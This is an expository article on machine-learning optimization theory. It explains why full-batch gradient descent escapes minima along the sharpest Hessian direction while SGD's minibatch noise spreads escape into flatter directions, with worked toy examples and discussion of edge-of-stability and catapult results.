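# How Gradient Descent and SGD Leave a Minimum: Sharp and Flat Escape Directions

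## Gradient descent, minibatch noise and what it means to leave a minimum

Gradient descent is the standard family of methods for training neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the network fits its training data for given parameter values. Training starts from random values and changes them step by step to lower the loss. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes each step from all the training data, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice in practice, uses a small random sample called a minibatch. Both methods move toward a minimum, a point where no small change in the parameters lowers the loss, but both can also leave one. This happens, for instance, when the learning rate, which scales every step, is too large for how sharply the loss curves around the minimum.

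In *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Wang and Wu (2023) concluded that GD leaves a minimum along the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, while SGD leaves with a substantial component along flatter directions.

Earlier work dealt mainly with how fast SGD escapes a minimum, and the two papers described here did not address which direction it takes. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) compared minibatch noise with noise of the same overall size spread evenly over all directions, and concluded that minibatch noise gets SGD out of sharp minima much faster. *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) treated SGD as descent on a smoothed copy of the loss, in which narrow minima disappear.

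Interest in the question comes from the flat-minima hypothesis, which holds that a network at a gently curved minimum should perform better on data outside its training set (generalize better). Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such regions correspond to simple networks that overfit little. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) reported that training with large minibatches reduced generalization by up to 5% and ended at much sharper minima. The hypothesis is disputed. Multiplying one layer of a network by a constant and dividing the next layer by it can change the sharpness without changing the network's outputs, and Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found sharp minima that generalize better than flat ones.

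### The loss near a minimum

Write θ for the list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. With n training examples, L(θ) is the average of n individual losses ℓᵢ(θ). In most of the theory each of these is half the squared difference between the network's output and the target for that example. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. GD repeats the update

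θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where η is the learning rate. Nothing in it is random. SGD uses the same update, but averages the individual gradients ∇ℓᵢ over only B examples, which it picks at random at each step.

At a minimum every slope is zero, so the shape of the surroundings shows up only in the second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix that collects them. Its eigenvectors are a set of mutually perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ belonging to each is the curvature of the loss along it. By convention λ₁ is the largest. If wᵢ is the displacement from the minimum along the i-th eigenvector, the loss close to the minimum exceeds its lowest value by approximately

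½(λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + …).

A bowl with two parameters is enough to show most of what follows:

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 0.1y²).

The curvature is 1 along x, the sharp direction, and 0.1 along y, the flatter one. Lines of equal loss are ellipses about three times as long in y as in x. The gradient is (x, 0.1y), so one GD step multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 0.1η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the general rule that on a quadratic loss in any number of dimensions, the coordinate along each eigenvector evolves independently and grows without limit if its curvature exceeds 2/η. At η = 2.5 that threshold is 0.8. Each step then multiplies x by −1.5 and y by 0.75, so the parameters jump back and forth across the bowl along x, further each time, while y shrinks toward zero. GD leaves the minimum even though the loss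 rises in every direction around it and has no other minimum.

On a real network, a quadratic describes only the beginning of such a departure. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows that GD's oscillations along the sharpest direction grow at first, as the quadratic predicts. The curvature then falls and the oscillations shrink, which a quadratic cannot reproduce because its curvature is fixed.

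### Where minibatch noise comes from

The bowl is also the loss of a small regression problem. The model multiplies its two inputs by x and y and adds the results. It has two training examples, with inputs (1, √0.1) and (1, −√0.1) and a target of 0 for both (√0.1 is about 0.32). Their losses are ½(x + √0.1·y)² and ½(x − √0.1·y)², and the average of the two is the bowl.

If the parameters start at (1, 0), displaced only in the sharp direction, the full gradient is (1, 0) and GD stays on the x-axis. The two individual gradients are (1, 0.32) and (1, −0.32), so SGD with a batch size of one leaves the axis whichever gradient it follows. The sideways components cancel on average, but each step uses only one of them. Minibatch noise is this difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient. In this example, it causes a displacement along one eigenvector to produce movement along another,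 which does not happen with GD.

The noise has mean zero. Its size and shape are in its covariance matrix Σ, which Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, write, for batches much smaller than the data set, as

Σ = (1/B) × [average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ].

The noise therefore weakens in proportion to 1/B as the batch size B grows. In networks trained on many examples, the noise also tends to be stronger in directions of higher curvature. This tendency is usually called noise alignment, and two examples are too few to show it properly.

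For squared error, each individual gradient is the error on that example multiplied by the gradient of the model's output. At the bottom of the bowl, the model fits both examples exactly, so both errors are zero and each individual gradient is zero, not just the average. Such a point is called an interpolating minimum. SGD started exactly there does not move, whatever the minibatch or learning rate, so theories of escape from interpolating minima start from a small displacement.

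If training examples contradict each other, however, the noise persists even at the minimum. Suppose two examples have the same input but targets of 1 and −1. The model does best by outputting 0 for both. The two gradients are then equal and opposite, so they cancel in the full average, but a batch of one contains only one of them. Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) studies this case, as do Wang and Wu. In that setting, the noise shrinks as SGD approaches the minimum and grows as it moves away. In the earlier two-example bowl, doubling the displacement doubles the noise.

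### Instability and barrier crossing

"Escape" covers two different mechanisms, and they give different answers about direction.

In escape by instability, the update itself amplifies small displacements at the chosen learning rate. For GD this means a curvature above 2/η. For SGD the natural test is mean-square stability, the condition that the average squared displacement does not grow. It is the stricter test, because noise adds to the squared displacement at every step. The two-example bowl shows the gap. At η = 1.9, GD multiplies x by −0.9 and y by 0.81 and settles back to the bottom. The averages for SGD with a batch of one follow from squaring its update:

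- the new average of x² is 0.81 times the old average of x², plus 0.361 times the old average of y²;
- the new average of y² is 0.656 times the old average of y², plus 0.361 times the old average of x².

Each coordinate would shrink on its own, but the noise makes each one increase the other, and after a few steps both averages grow by about 10% per step. GD therefore stays at this minimum, while SGD leaves it at the same learning rate. This kind of growth is quick because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the number of steps needed rises only with the logarithm of the ratio of the final loss to the initial loss.

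In escape by barrier crossing, SGD starts at a locally stable minimum, where small displacements die out, and leaves only when a rare run of noise carries the parameters over a rise in the loss. The model comes from physics, where heat occasionally shakes a particle out of an energy well, at a rate that falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that the parameters are trapped without noise, and that even with noise the wait can be extremely long if the barrier is high relative to the noise. In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) consider a sharp valley and a flat valley separated by a saddle point, where the loss falls away on two opposite sides and rises in every other direction. Assuming small noise, they calculate the average time to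 cross it.

The two mechanisms can lead to different escape directions. Suppose the bowl is part of a larger landscape where the loss rises forever along x, but along y reaches a crest at y = 5 and then drops into another valley. GD at η = 2.5 still leaves along x, because its escape depends only on the curvatures at the bottom. SGD at a small learning rate, if it leaves at all, must cross the crest along y. If the crest were on the x-axis instead, SGD would have to leave along x, and GD's direction would not change. In barrier crossing, the escape direction depends on the position of the pass as well as the shape of the noise, and the pass may lie in a sharp direction or a flat one. Seeing SGD drift off along a flatter direction therefore does not establish which mechanism is at work.

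### Three things called "flat"

The literature uses "flat" to describe a direction with lower curvature, a direction with no curvature, or a whole minimum. Much confusion about escape comes from switching between these meanings.

In Wang and Wu's result on escape, a *flatter direction* is an eigenvector whose curvature is positive but lower than that of the sharpest eigenvectors. In the bowl, it is y. Moving along y raises the loss, but by less than moving the same distance along x.

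A *zero-curvature direction* runs along a connected set of minima, and the loss does not change along it to second order. Large networks have many of these directions. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that when a network with smooth activation functions has n parameters and can fit d examples exactly, with n larger than d, the parameter settings with zero loss typically form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. At a typical point on that surface, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 single-number targets would have 950,000 zero-curvature directions. Near an interpolating minimum, these directions play no part in the escape. To first order, no example's output changes along them, so neither the full gradient nor the minibatch noise has a component there. Mori and colleagues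 describe the motion of SGD along them as frozen.

A *flatter minimum* is a different place, with lower curvatures of its own. Wang and Wu give a toy landscape that separates it neatly from the other two:

L(w₁, w₂) = w₂² / [2(w₁² + 1)].

Every point with w₂ = 0 is a minimum, so the curvature along the valley floor, in the w₁ direction, is zero. The curvature across the valley is 1/(1 + w₁²), which falls from 1 at w₁ = 0 to 0.1 at w₁ = 3. Moving along the floor away from w₁ = 0 therefore leads to flatter minima, even though each point on the floor has only one direction of positive curvature. In the bowl, by contrast, one direction is flatter than the other, but there is no other minimum to reach.

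A zero-curvature direction also doesn't have to lead somewhere flatter. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, study networks whose output is a plain product of weight matrices. Scaling one matrix up and its neighbor down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, but the sum of the curvatures can grow without limit along the way. So even if training leaves a minimum through flatter directions, it takes a separate argument to show that it ends up somewhere flatter.

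### Two measures of direction

A displacement usually has components along many eigenvectors, so describing the direction of escape requires a numerical measure. Wang and Wu use two, both of which divide the eigenvectors into the k sharpest and the rest.

Their ratio D is the average loss energy in the flatter group of directions divided by that in the sharp group. The loss energy of a direction is the part of the loss due to displacement along it, which is proportional to λᵢwᵢ². Their ratio P uses squared distance, wᵢ², instead, so it ignores curvature and compares how far the parameters have moved, on average, along the directions in each group.

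At the displacement x = 1, y = 2 in the bowl, with k = 1, the loss energies are in the ratio 1 to 0.4, so D is 0.4 and the sharp direction accounts for 71% of the rise in the loss. The squared distances are 1 and 4, so P is 4 and the flatter direction accounts for 80% of the squared displacement. Which direction has the larger share depends on the measure used whenever y is between 1 and about 3.2 times x.

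The unstable SGD run at η = 1.9 is a less artificial case. Its averages settle into a fixed proportion, with the flatter direction holding about 45% of the squared distance but only 7% of the loss energy. GD at a learning rate just above its own threshold would drive both figures to zero. SGD therefore differs from GD on both measures here, but its flatter component looks large only in squared distance. With only one flatter direction, most of the loss energy stays in the sharp one. Wang and Wu's stronger claim, that the sharpest direction's share can become negligible, applies to Hessians with many sizable curvatures, where the contributions of the flatter directions add up.

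P is never smaller than D, because dividing out the curvatures always gives the flatter group more weight, and P also counts movement along zero-curvature directions, which D leaves out. D requires the whole set of curvatures, which takes too much computation for a large network. Wang and Wu therefore measured plain distance inside and outside the few sharpest directions for the image classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-110, so their evidence for large networks uses P, which gives flatter directions more weight.

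## Theory of gradient descent: why it leaves along the sharpest direction

Near any minimum, as in the bowl, the slope along the i-th eigenvector is λᵢwᵢ, so each GD step multiplies the displacement by a fixed factor:

wᵢ → (1 − ηλᵢ)wᵢ.

If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the displacement shrinks and keeps its sign. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the displacement still shrinks, but the parameters cross to the other side of the bottom at every step. If ηλ is above 2, the displacement grows. Along a zero-curvature direction the factor is 1, so the displacement does not change.

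Once ηλ₁ exceeds 2, displacement grows in no direction faster than in the sharpest one. The factor 1 − ηλ, which multiplies the displacement at each step, falls from 1 at zero curvature to 1 − ηλ₁, which is below −1. Flatter directions have factors between these two values, all smaller in magnitude than 1 − ηλ₁, so displacements along them either shrink or grow more slowly. Because the growth is exponential, even a modest difference between two factors soon determines which displacement is larger.

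Wang and Wu state the result in their Proposition 5.3, using the loss-energy ratio D with only the sharpest direction in the sharp group (k = 1). If η is greater than 2/λ₁, then after t steps

D ≤ [sum over i ≥ 2 of λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗwᵢ²] / [λ₁(1 − ηλ₁)²ᵗw₁²],

where the w's are the starting displacements. D falls to zero exponentially fast under two conditions: w₁ is not zero, and λ₁ is strictly greater than λ₂. The condition on w₁ hardly matters in practice, since a random starting point has no component at all along the sharpest direction with probability zero. A very small component only delays the outcome.

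### One sharp direction against 999 flatter ones

GD can leave along the sharpest direction even when the flatter directions start with far more loss energy. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, one with curvature 1 and the rest with curvature 0.1, and GD starts with a displacement of 1 along each. The flatter directions together hold 99.9 times as much loss energy as the sharp one. At a learning rate of 4/1.1, or about 3.64, each step multiplies the sharp displacement by −2.64 and each flatter displacement by 0.64. Loss energy depends on the square of the displacement, so the ratio D falls by a factor of about 17 per step, from 99.9 to 5.8, then 0.34, then 0.02. After three steps, the sharp direction holds 98% of the loss energy.

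This barely shows in the total loss at first. The loss drops from 50 to 24 on the first step, because nearly all of it comes from the shrinking directions, and it passes its starting value only on the third step, when it reaches 171. Measured by squared distance (the ratio P), the change takes about one step longer, with P at 0.2 after three steps and 0.01 after four. If the sharp displacement had started a thousand times smaller, GD would have needed about five more steps to reach the same ratios.

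The learning rate in this example is 4/(λ₁ + λ₂), the formula that Wang and Wu used for GD when they compared it with SGD on linear regression. It always lies between 2/λ₁ and 2/λ₂, so the component along the sharpest direction grows and all the others shrink. This makes the example a clean check of the proposition, but it also means that GD could escape only along that direction.

### When several directions are sharp

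*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) illustrates the more general case with two directions. GD oscillates along the sharper one when η is between 2/λ₁ and 2/λ₂, and along both when η is above 2/λ₂. On a quadratic, the sharper direction still dominates eventually, but this may take too long to matter. With curvatures of 1 and 0.99 and η = 2.5, each step multiplies the displacements along the two directions by −1.5 and −1.475. The second direction's loss relative to the first's halves only every 21 steps, and in that time the displacement along the first grows about 5,000-fold. A real loss would probably stop being approximately quadratic well before then, so the parameters would leave along a mixture of the two directions that depends mostly on where they started.

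If the two curvatures are exactly equal, the mixture never changes. No single direction is then the sharpest, since any combination of the two eigenvectors is also an eigenvector with the same curvature. It is safer to say that GD leaves along some combination of the sharpest directions. The ratio D still goes to zero if it counts the whole group as sharp.

### How oscillation lowers the curvature

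Once GD has begun to leave, it can come to rest again only if the curvature changes from place to place, as it does in this small landscape:

L(x, z) = ½(1 − z)x², for z below 1.

Like Wang and Wu's curved valley, it has a floor made up of minima, here at x = 0. The curvature across the valley is 1 − z, so the minima get flatter as z increases. A GD step multiplies x by 1 − η(1 − z) and adds ½ηx² to z. This addition is positive on both sides of the valley. At η = 2.5, GD is stable only where the curvature is below 0.8. Starting from x = 0.1 and z = 0, it does the following:

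| Step | x | Curvature across the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.39 |

GD leaves along x, as the quadratic predicts, and the swings grow for four steps. Each swing also moves the parameters along the floor, and at step 4 the curvature drops below 0.8. The swings then die out, and GD settles at a minimum with less than half the original curvature. Its final displacement lies entirely along the floor, where the curvature was zero, even though it escaped along the sharp direction.

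If GD leaves a minimum and converges to another at the same learning rate η, the largest curvature must be lower at the new minimum. GD left the old minimum because the largest curvature there was above 2/η, and it can settle only where the largest curvature is below 2/η. The other curvatures could still be higher at the new minimum than at the old one.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out the general version. They follow the sharpness S, which is the largest curvature at the current parameters, and its gradient ∇S, which points toward higher sharpness. Suppose GD is displaced by x from some reference point along the sharpest eigenvector, u. Including the third derivatives of the loss, the gradient there is approximately

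∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

with ∇L, S and ∇S taken at the reference point. The middle term produces the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, so it largely cancels over two steps. The last term depends on x² and always has the same sign. Subtracting it moves the parameters toward lower sharpness, as if GD were also minimizing S with a learning rate of ½ηx².

In a simplified version of their analysis, two equations describe the motion. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, α the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness (per unit of learning rate), and β the squared length of ∇S:

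- xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ
- yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows exponentially. When the size of x exceeds √(2α/β), the x² term outweighs α and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness falls below 2/η, then shrinks, and the cycle begins again. In the valley above, α is zero because the loss has no slope along the floor, so nothing raises the sharpness again and there is only one excursion.

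The mechanism works only where the sharpness has a nonzero slope. At w₁ = 0 in Wang and Wu's curved valley, for example, the curvature is at its peak, so nothing pushes GD either way. Damian and colleagues also warn that GD may diverge before the sharpness falls if η is far above the limit.

Their main theorem is narrower than the mechanism. It shows that, for a limited number of steps, GD stays close to the path of a constrained method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The theorem assumes that only one curvature is near 2/η, that descent keeps increasing the sharpness, and that the higher derivatives meet certain conditions. In experiments with a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, the predicted loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path closely matched the measured values. Some other runs,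 especially with logistic loss, violated the condition on the fourth derivatives and required a more general version of the equations.

### The edge of stability

Damian and colleagues were explaining behavior that Cohen and colleagues had observed in 2021. Cohen's group trained a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures. At a learning rate of 2/600, low enough that the sharpness never reached 2/η, the sharpness rose through almost all of training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening.

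At η = 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200. Cohen and colleagues paused training when the sharpness reached this limit, recorded the sharpest eigenvector, and resumed. The position along that eigenvector swung back and forth with growing amplitude. The swings were at first too small to affect the loss, but about 215 steps later the loss spiked. GD did not diverge after the spike. The loss kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. They called this regime the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

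This is the usual state of full-batch training at practical learning rates. For a VGG image classifier trained on the full CIFAR-10 set, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if the steps were infinitely small. Keeping GD below the limit throughout would therefore take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes the limit, and in runs with momentum the sharpness also settled at the new limit. With SGD, the sharpness levels off below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) attributes this gap to minibatch noise.

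In these runs on a real network, GD at the limit first departed along the sharpest eigenvector, and the departure grew as the quadratic model predicts. This confirms the theory's account of direction, although the runs are not strictly escapes from a minimum, because the loss was still falling when the oscillation began.

### Several unstable directions and central flows

In long runs, more than one curvature often reaches the limit. In their 2024 work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The largest curvature reached the limit around step 2,900, and GD oscillated along its eigenvector. The second-largest curvature reached the limit at about step 3,600, and from then on GD oscillated along both eigenvectors. A third curvature reached the limit later in training.

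With several unstable directions the oscillations affect one another, and the exact motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average the oscillations out and follow the mean position, which moves along a smooth curve that they call the central flow. For a single unstable direction it obeys

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η. That value is 2α/β, the square of the amplitude at which the sharpness begins to fall in the equations of Damian and colleagues. When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix takes the place of σ², with components only along the eigenvectors whose curvature is at the limit. For the Vision Transformer, this matrix closely predicted the average squared swing along each of the three directions.

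The central flow separates two motions that "the direction in which GD leaves" could refer to. The first is a swing back and forth within the sharpest group of eigenvectors, which averages to zero. The second is ordinary descent with its sharpness-raising part removed, which can carry the parameters a long way through flatter directions. The direction measured during a swing could therefore differ greatly from the direction measured between two positions a thousand steps apart.

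The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the approximation becomes less accurate as the learning rate increases. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. This appears to be more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. More recent work addresses some of these gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow by perturbation theory, and *Edge Flow* (2026) is a continuous-time model that keeps the spikes and the rise and fall of the sharpness instead of averaging them out.

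Two other papers from 2026 bear on where GD can settle. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an explanation of why training drives the sharpness to 2/η from any starting point, which the self-stabilization account assumes. Litman also identifies the directions that can sustain a steady two-step oscillation, in which GD neither settles nor leaves. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, extend convergence results for large learning rates from an isolated flat minimum to a connected set of flat minima, as arises in matrix factorization.

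GD can drift toward flatter minima even without growing oscillations. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) compares GD on shallow linear networks with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. GD ends at a flatter minimum because each finite step adds a small effect of order η².

### The catapult

At the edge of stability the sharpness creeps up to the limit. If training starts well above it, GD can instead make one large excursion. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult and analyzed it in a network simple enough to solve. Its output f is the product of two weight vectors of length n, divided by √n, and it has one training example with a target of 0. They measure curvature by λ, the combined squared length of the two vectors divided by n, which equals the Hessian's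 largest eigenvalue at any minimum of this network. Each GD step gives exactly

- fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n)fₜ
- λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

In a wide network, n is large and the terms divided by n are negligible at first, so each step multiplies the output f by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ starts above 2, f grows in magnitude until f² is comparable to n, which takes a number of steps proportional to log n. If ηλ started between 2 and 4, the curvature then falls below 2/η, after which the loss drops to zero. If ηλ started above 4, the curvature increases and training diverges.

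Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for the same thresholds in larger networks, including a fully connected network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The value of 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, was 6.25 for the MNIST network and 0.18 for the Wide ResNet. At learning rates η above these values, the loss rose and came back down within 10 steps, and the curvature ended below 2/η. The upper threshold did not hold for networks with ReLU units, a common type, which still trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀.

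They trained both networks with SGD, so these experiments are weaker evidence about GD than the algebra is, although they expected SGD and GD to behave the same way as long as noise did not dominate. They also ran full-batch GD on 512 MNIST images, where the best accuracy came at learning rates above 2/λ₀ and close to 12/λ₀. All of these runs started from random weights, so they tested how training leaves a region that is too sharp, not how it leaves a minimum it has already found. Cohen and colleagues (2021) suggest that the edge of stability is related to catapults and may be an endless series of very small ones.

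### Full-batch escape in a trained network

Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2023), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, started much closer to a minimum. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data) using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, to bring it near a minimum that a small learning rate would find. They then switched to full-batch GD and compared learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 from that point. At 0.01, the loss first jumped sharply, then fell, and the parameters moved toward a different part of the landscape. When they lowered the learning rate back to 0.001 after 400 steps, GD continued along the new path.

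Full-batch GD has no minibatch noise, so the larger learning rate alone must account for the change in trajectory. Another experiment suggests that noise is not a substitute for a larger learning rate. Mohtashami and colleagues ran SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but used every minibatch ten times in a row, which restores roughly the amount of noise present at 0.01. Test accuracy improved but remained below that of ordinary SGD at 0.01.

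The evidence on direction is weaker. Mohtashami and colleagues plotted the paths along the two directions in which the parameters had moved most, not along eigenvectors of the Hessian. An escape along the sharpest direction would produce a loss spike followed by a lasting change of course, but the plot cannot show whether the first swings were in that direction.

They also proved that GD can reach a better minimum in this way, for functions with a sharp local minimum inside a much gentler region that slopes toward the global one. A large enough learning rate makes GD unstable at the sharp minimum but stable in the region around it. Under their conditions, GD from a random start almost surely reaches the global minimum, whereas with a small learning rate it can get stuck. The proof requires a large difference in curvature between the two regions and enough distance between the minima. Without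 that distance, GD can repeatedly leave the sharp minimum and fall back in.

Mohtashami and colleagues distinguish such an escape from oscillation at the edge of stability, where the parameters swing around roughly the same center. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* shows both on the Hölder table function, a two-parameter test surface with many separate basins. With a fixed learning rate, GD oscillated inside the basin where it started. When the learning rate was increased, GD jumped out and continued in a flatter basin, where the sharpness was about 2/η.

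## Theory of SGD at too large a learning rate: many directions grow together

GD acts on each eigenvector separately, but minibatch noise couples them, as in the two-example bowl. A network has many more than two directions, and the coupling between them determines how SGD leaves a minimum. To work out how, we need a formula for the noise.

### The size and shape of the noise

Let rᵢ be the model's error on example i (its output minus the target) and gᵢ the gradient of its output with respect to the parameters. With squared error, the loss on the example is ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², and the gradient of this loss is rᵢgᵢ. The first part of the noise covariance is therefore

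average of rᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ = 2 × average of ℓᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ.

The next step replaces the average of this product with the product of the two averages. This is accurate if the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient. Mori and colleagues call it the decoupling approximation, and consider it reasonable for large networks, whose output gradients behave like random vectors. The result is 2L·G, where G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. The second part of the covariance, ∇L∇Lᵀ, is usually small compared with the individual gradients. Leaving it out and dividing by the batch size gives

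Σ ≈ (2L/B)·G.

The Hessian is G plus the average of rᵢ∇²fᵢ, where ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output on example i. At an interpolating minimum every error is zero, so the Hessian equals G. Near such a minimum, the noise along an eigenvector is proportional to both the loss and the curvature along that eigenvector. Moving along any eigenvector with positive curvature raises the loss, which strengthens the noise along all the others.

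Wu and colleagues derived the exact noise covariance for models whose output is linear in the inputs, even if it is nonlinear in the parameters, assuming Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. For a batch size of one, it is 2L·G + ∇L∇Lᵀ. The ∇L∇Lᵀ term can at most double the noise in any direction, so the approximation 2L·G is never off by more than a factor of two for these models.

Decoupling also fails completely if every example's output gradient is perpendicular to all the others. Moving along one of these gradients then creates an error on that example alone, so no minibatch gradient has a component in any other direction, and the displacement does not spread. With a batch size of one and an unstable learning rate, the average squared displacement grows fastest in the sharpest direction, as it does with GD. SGD spreads displacement to other directions only because examples' output gradients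 overlap, so that one displacement causes errors on many examples.

### What Wang and Wu proved about alignment

Wang and Wu regard the full matrix formula as a heuristic that is too strong to hold in general. They instead compared the noise with the formula on two less demanding measures, each equal to 1 when the formula is right. *Loss alignment* compares the average amount the noise adds to the loss in one step, and *directional alignment* compares the strength of the noise along one chosen direction.

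Their theorems all assume squared error and Gaussian inputs, and hold with high probability over the training data:

- For models linear in their d inputs, including linear networks of any depth, both measures lie between about 1 and 2 once the number of examples reaches the order of d². The bounds hold at every parameter setting and do not depend on the number of parameters.
- For ordinary linear regression, far fewer examples are enough. Loss alignment is close to 1 if the inputs vary substantially in many directions, and the bounds on directional alignment hold for a fixed list of directions with roughly d log d examples.
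- For two-layer networks, they bounded loss alignment only. The output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, and the slope of the activation function must stay between two positive numbers, α and β. The measure then lies roughly between α²/β² and β²/α².

The upper limit of 2 in the first result is correct for the noise after subtracting ∇L∇Lᵀ, but Wang and Wu define both measures before the subtraction. With their definition, a model with a single Gaussian input gives a value near 3, however many examples there are. Correcting the limit changes only a constant in what follows.

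The limitations of the two-layer result are more serious. For a leaky ReLU unit with slopes of 0.1 and 1, its bounds on alignment are 0.01 and 100, and it excludes the ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. It also covers only the total effect on the loss, while the theorem on escape requires alignment along every eigenvector, which has to be measured for nonlinear networks.

### How displacement spreads

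An SGD step multiplies the displacement wᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, as GD does, and adds noise. The noise averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when the new displacement is squared and averaged:

average of wᵢ² → (1 − ηλᵢ)² × (average of wᵢ²) + η² × (2L/B) × λᵢ.

Now let eᵢ be λᵢ times the average of wᵢ², which is twice the average loss energy of direction i. Close to an interpolating minimum, 2L is the sum of all the e's. Multiplying the equation by λᵢ gives

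eᵢ → (1 − ηλᵢ)²eᵢ + (η²λᵢ²/B)(e₁ + e₂ + …).

The first term is the GD update. The second is the coupling, which adds energy to each direction in proportion to the total energy across all directions. The amount added is also proportional to λᵢ², the square of the direction's curvature. One factor of λᵢ arises because the noise is stronger in sharper directions, and the other because the same movement raises the loss more there.

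After a few steps, the e's usually settle into fixed proportions, and all of them grow or shrink by the same factor ρ per step. Setting the new eᵢ equal to ρeᵢ gives

share of direction i = (η²λᵢ²/B) / [ρ − (1 − ηλᵢ)²],

where ρ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If ρ is above 1, every direction of positive curvature grows, including those in which the GD part of the update shrinks the displacement. If ρ is also much larger than all the (1 − ηλᵢ)² terms, the shares are nearly proportional to λᵢ².

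### The escape theorem

Wang and Wu's Theorem 5.2 reaches the same λ² proportions without assuming that the noise formula is exact. It applies to the linearized dynamics around an interpolating minimum, and has two further assumptions:

- For every displacement and every eigenvector, the average squared noise lies between A₁Lλᵢ and A₂Lλᵢ, for some positive constants A₁ and A₂.
- The learning rate is η = β/‖G‖_F, with β above a certain constant. Here ‖G‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures.

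SGD then escapes. For any k, after a number of steps that depends only logarithmically on the starting conditions,

D ≳ [sum of λᵢ² over the flatter directions] / [sum of λᵢ² over the k sharpest directions].

The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". D, defined earlier, is the average loss energy in the flatter group divided by that in the sharp group.

The proof tracks the total energy of each group. At every step, noise adds energy to the flatter group, in an amount at least proportional to η² times the loss times the sum of the group's squared curvatures. Noise adds energy to the sharp group in the same way, but the sharp group also keeps some of its old energy. If only new energy mattered, D would be at least the stated ratio, up to a constant.

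The remaining term is the energy that the sharp group keeps from one step to the next. When η is above 1/λ₁, the kept fraction is at most (ηλ₁)². This is no larger than the factor that multiplies the noise, so the kept energy affects only the constant. At lower learning rates, the kept energy doesn't grow, while noise multiplies the total loss by more than 1 at every step, so the kept energy soon becomes a small part of the total.

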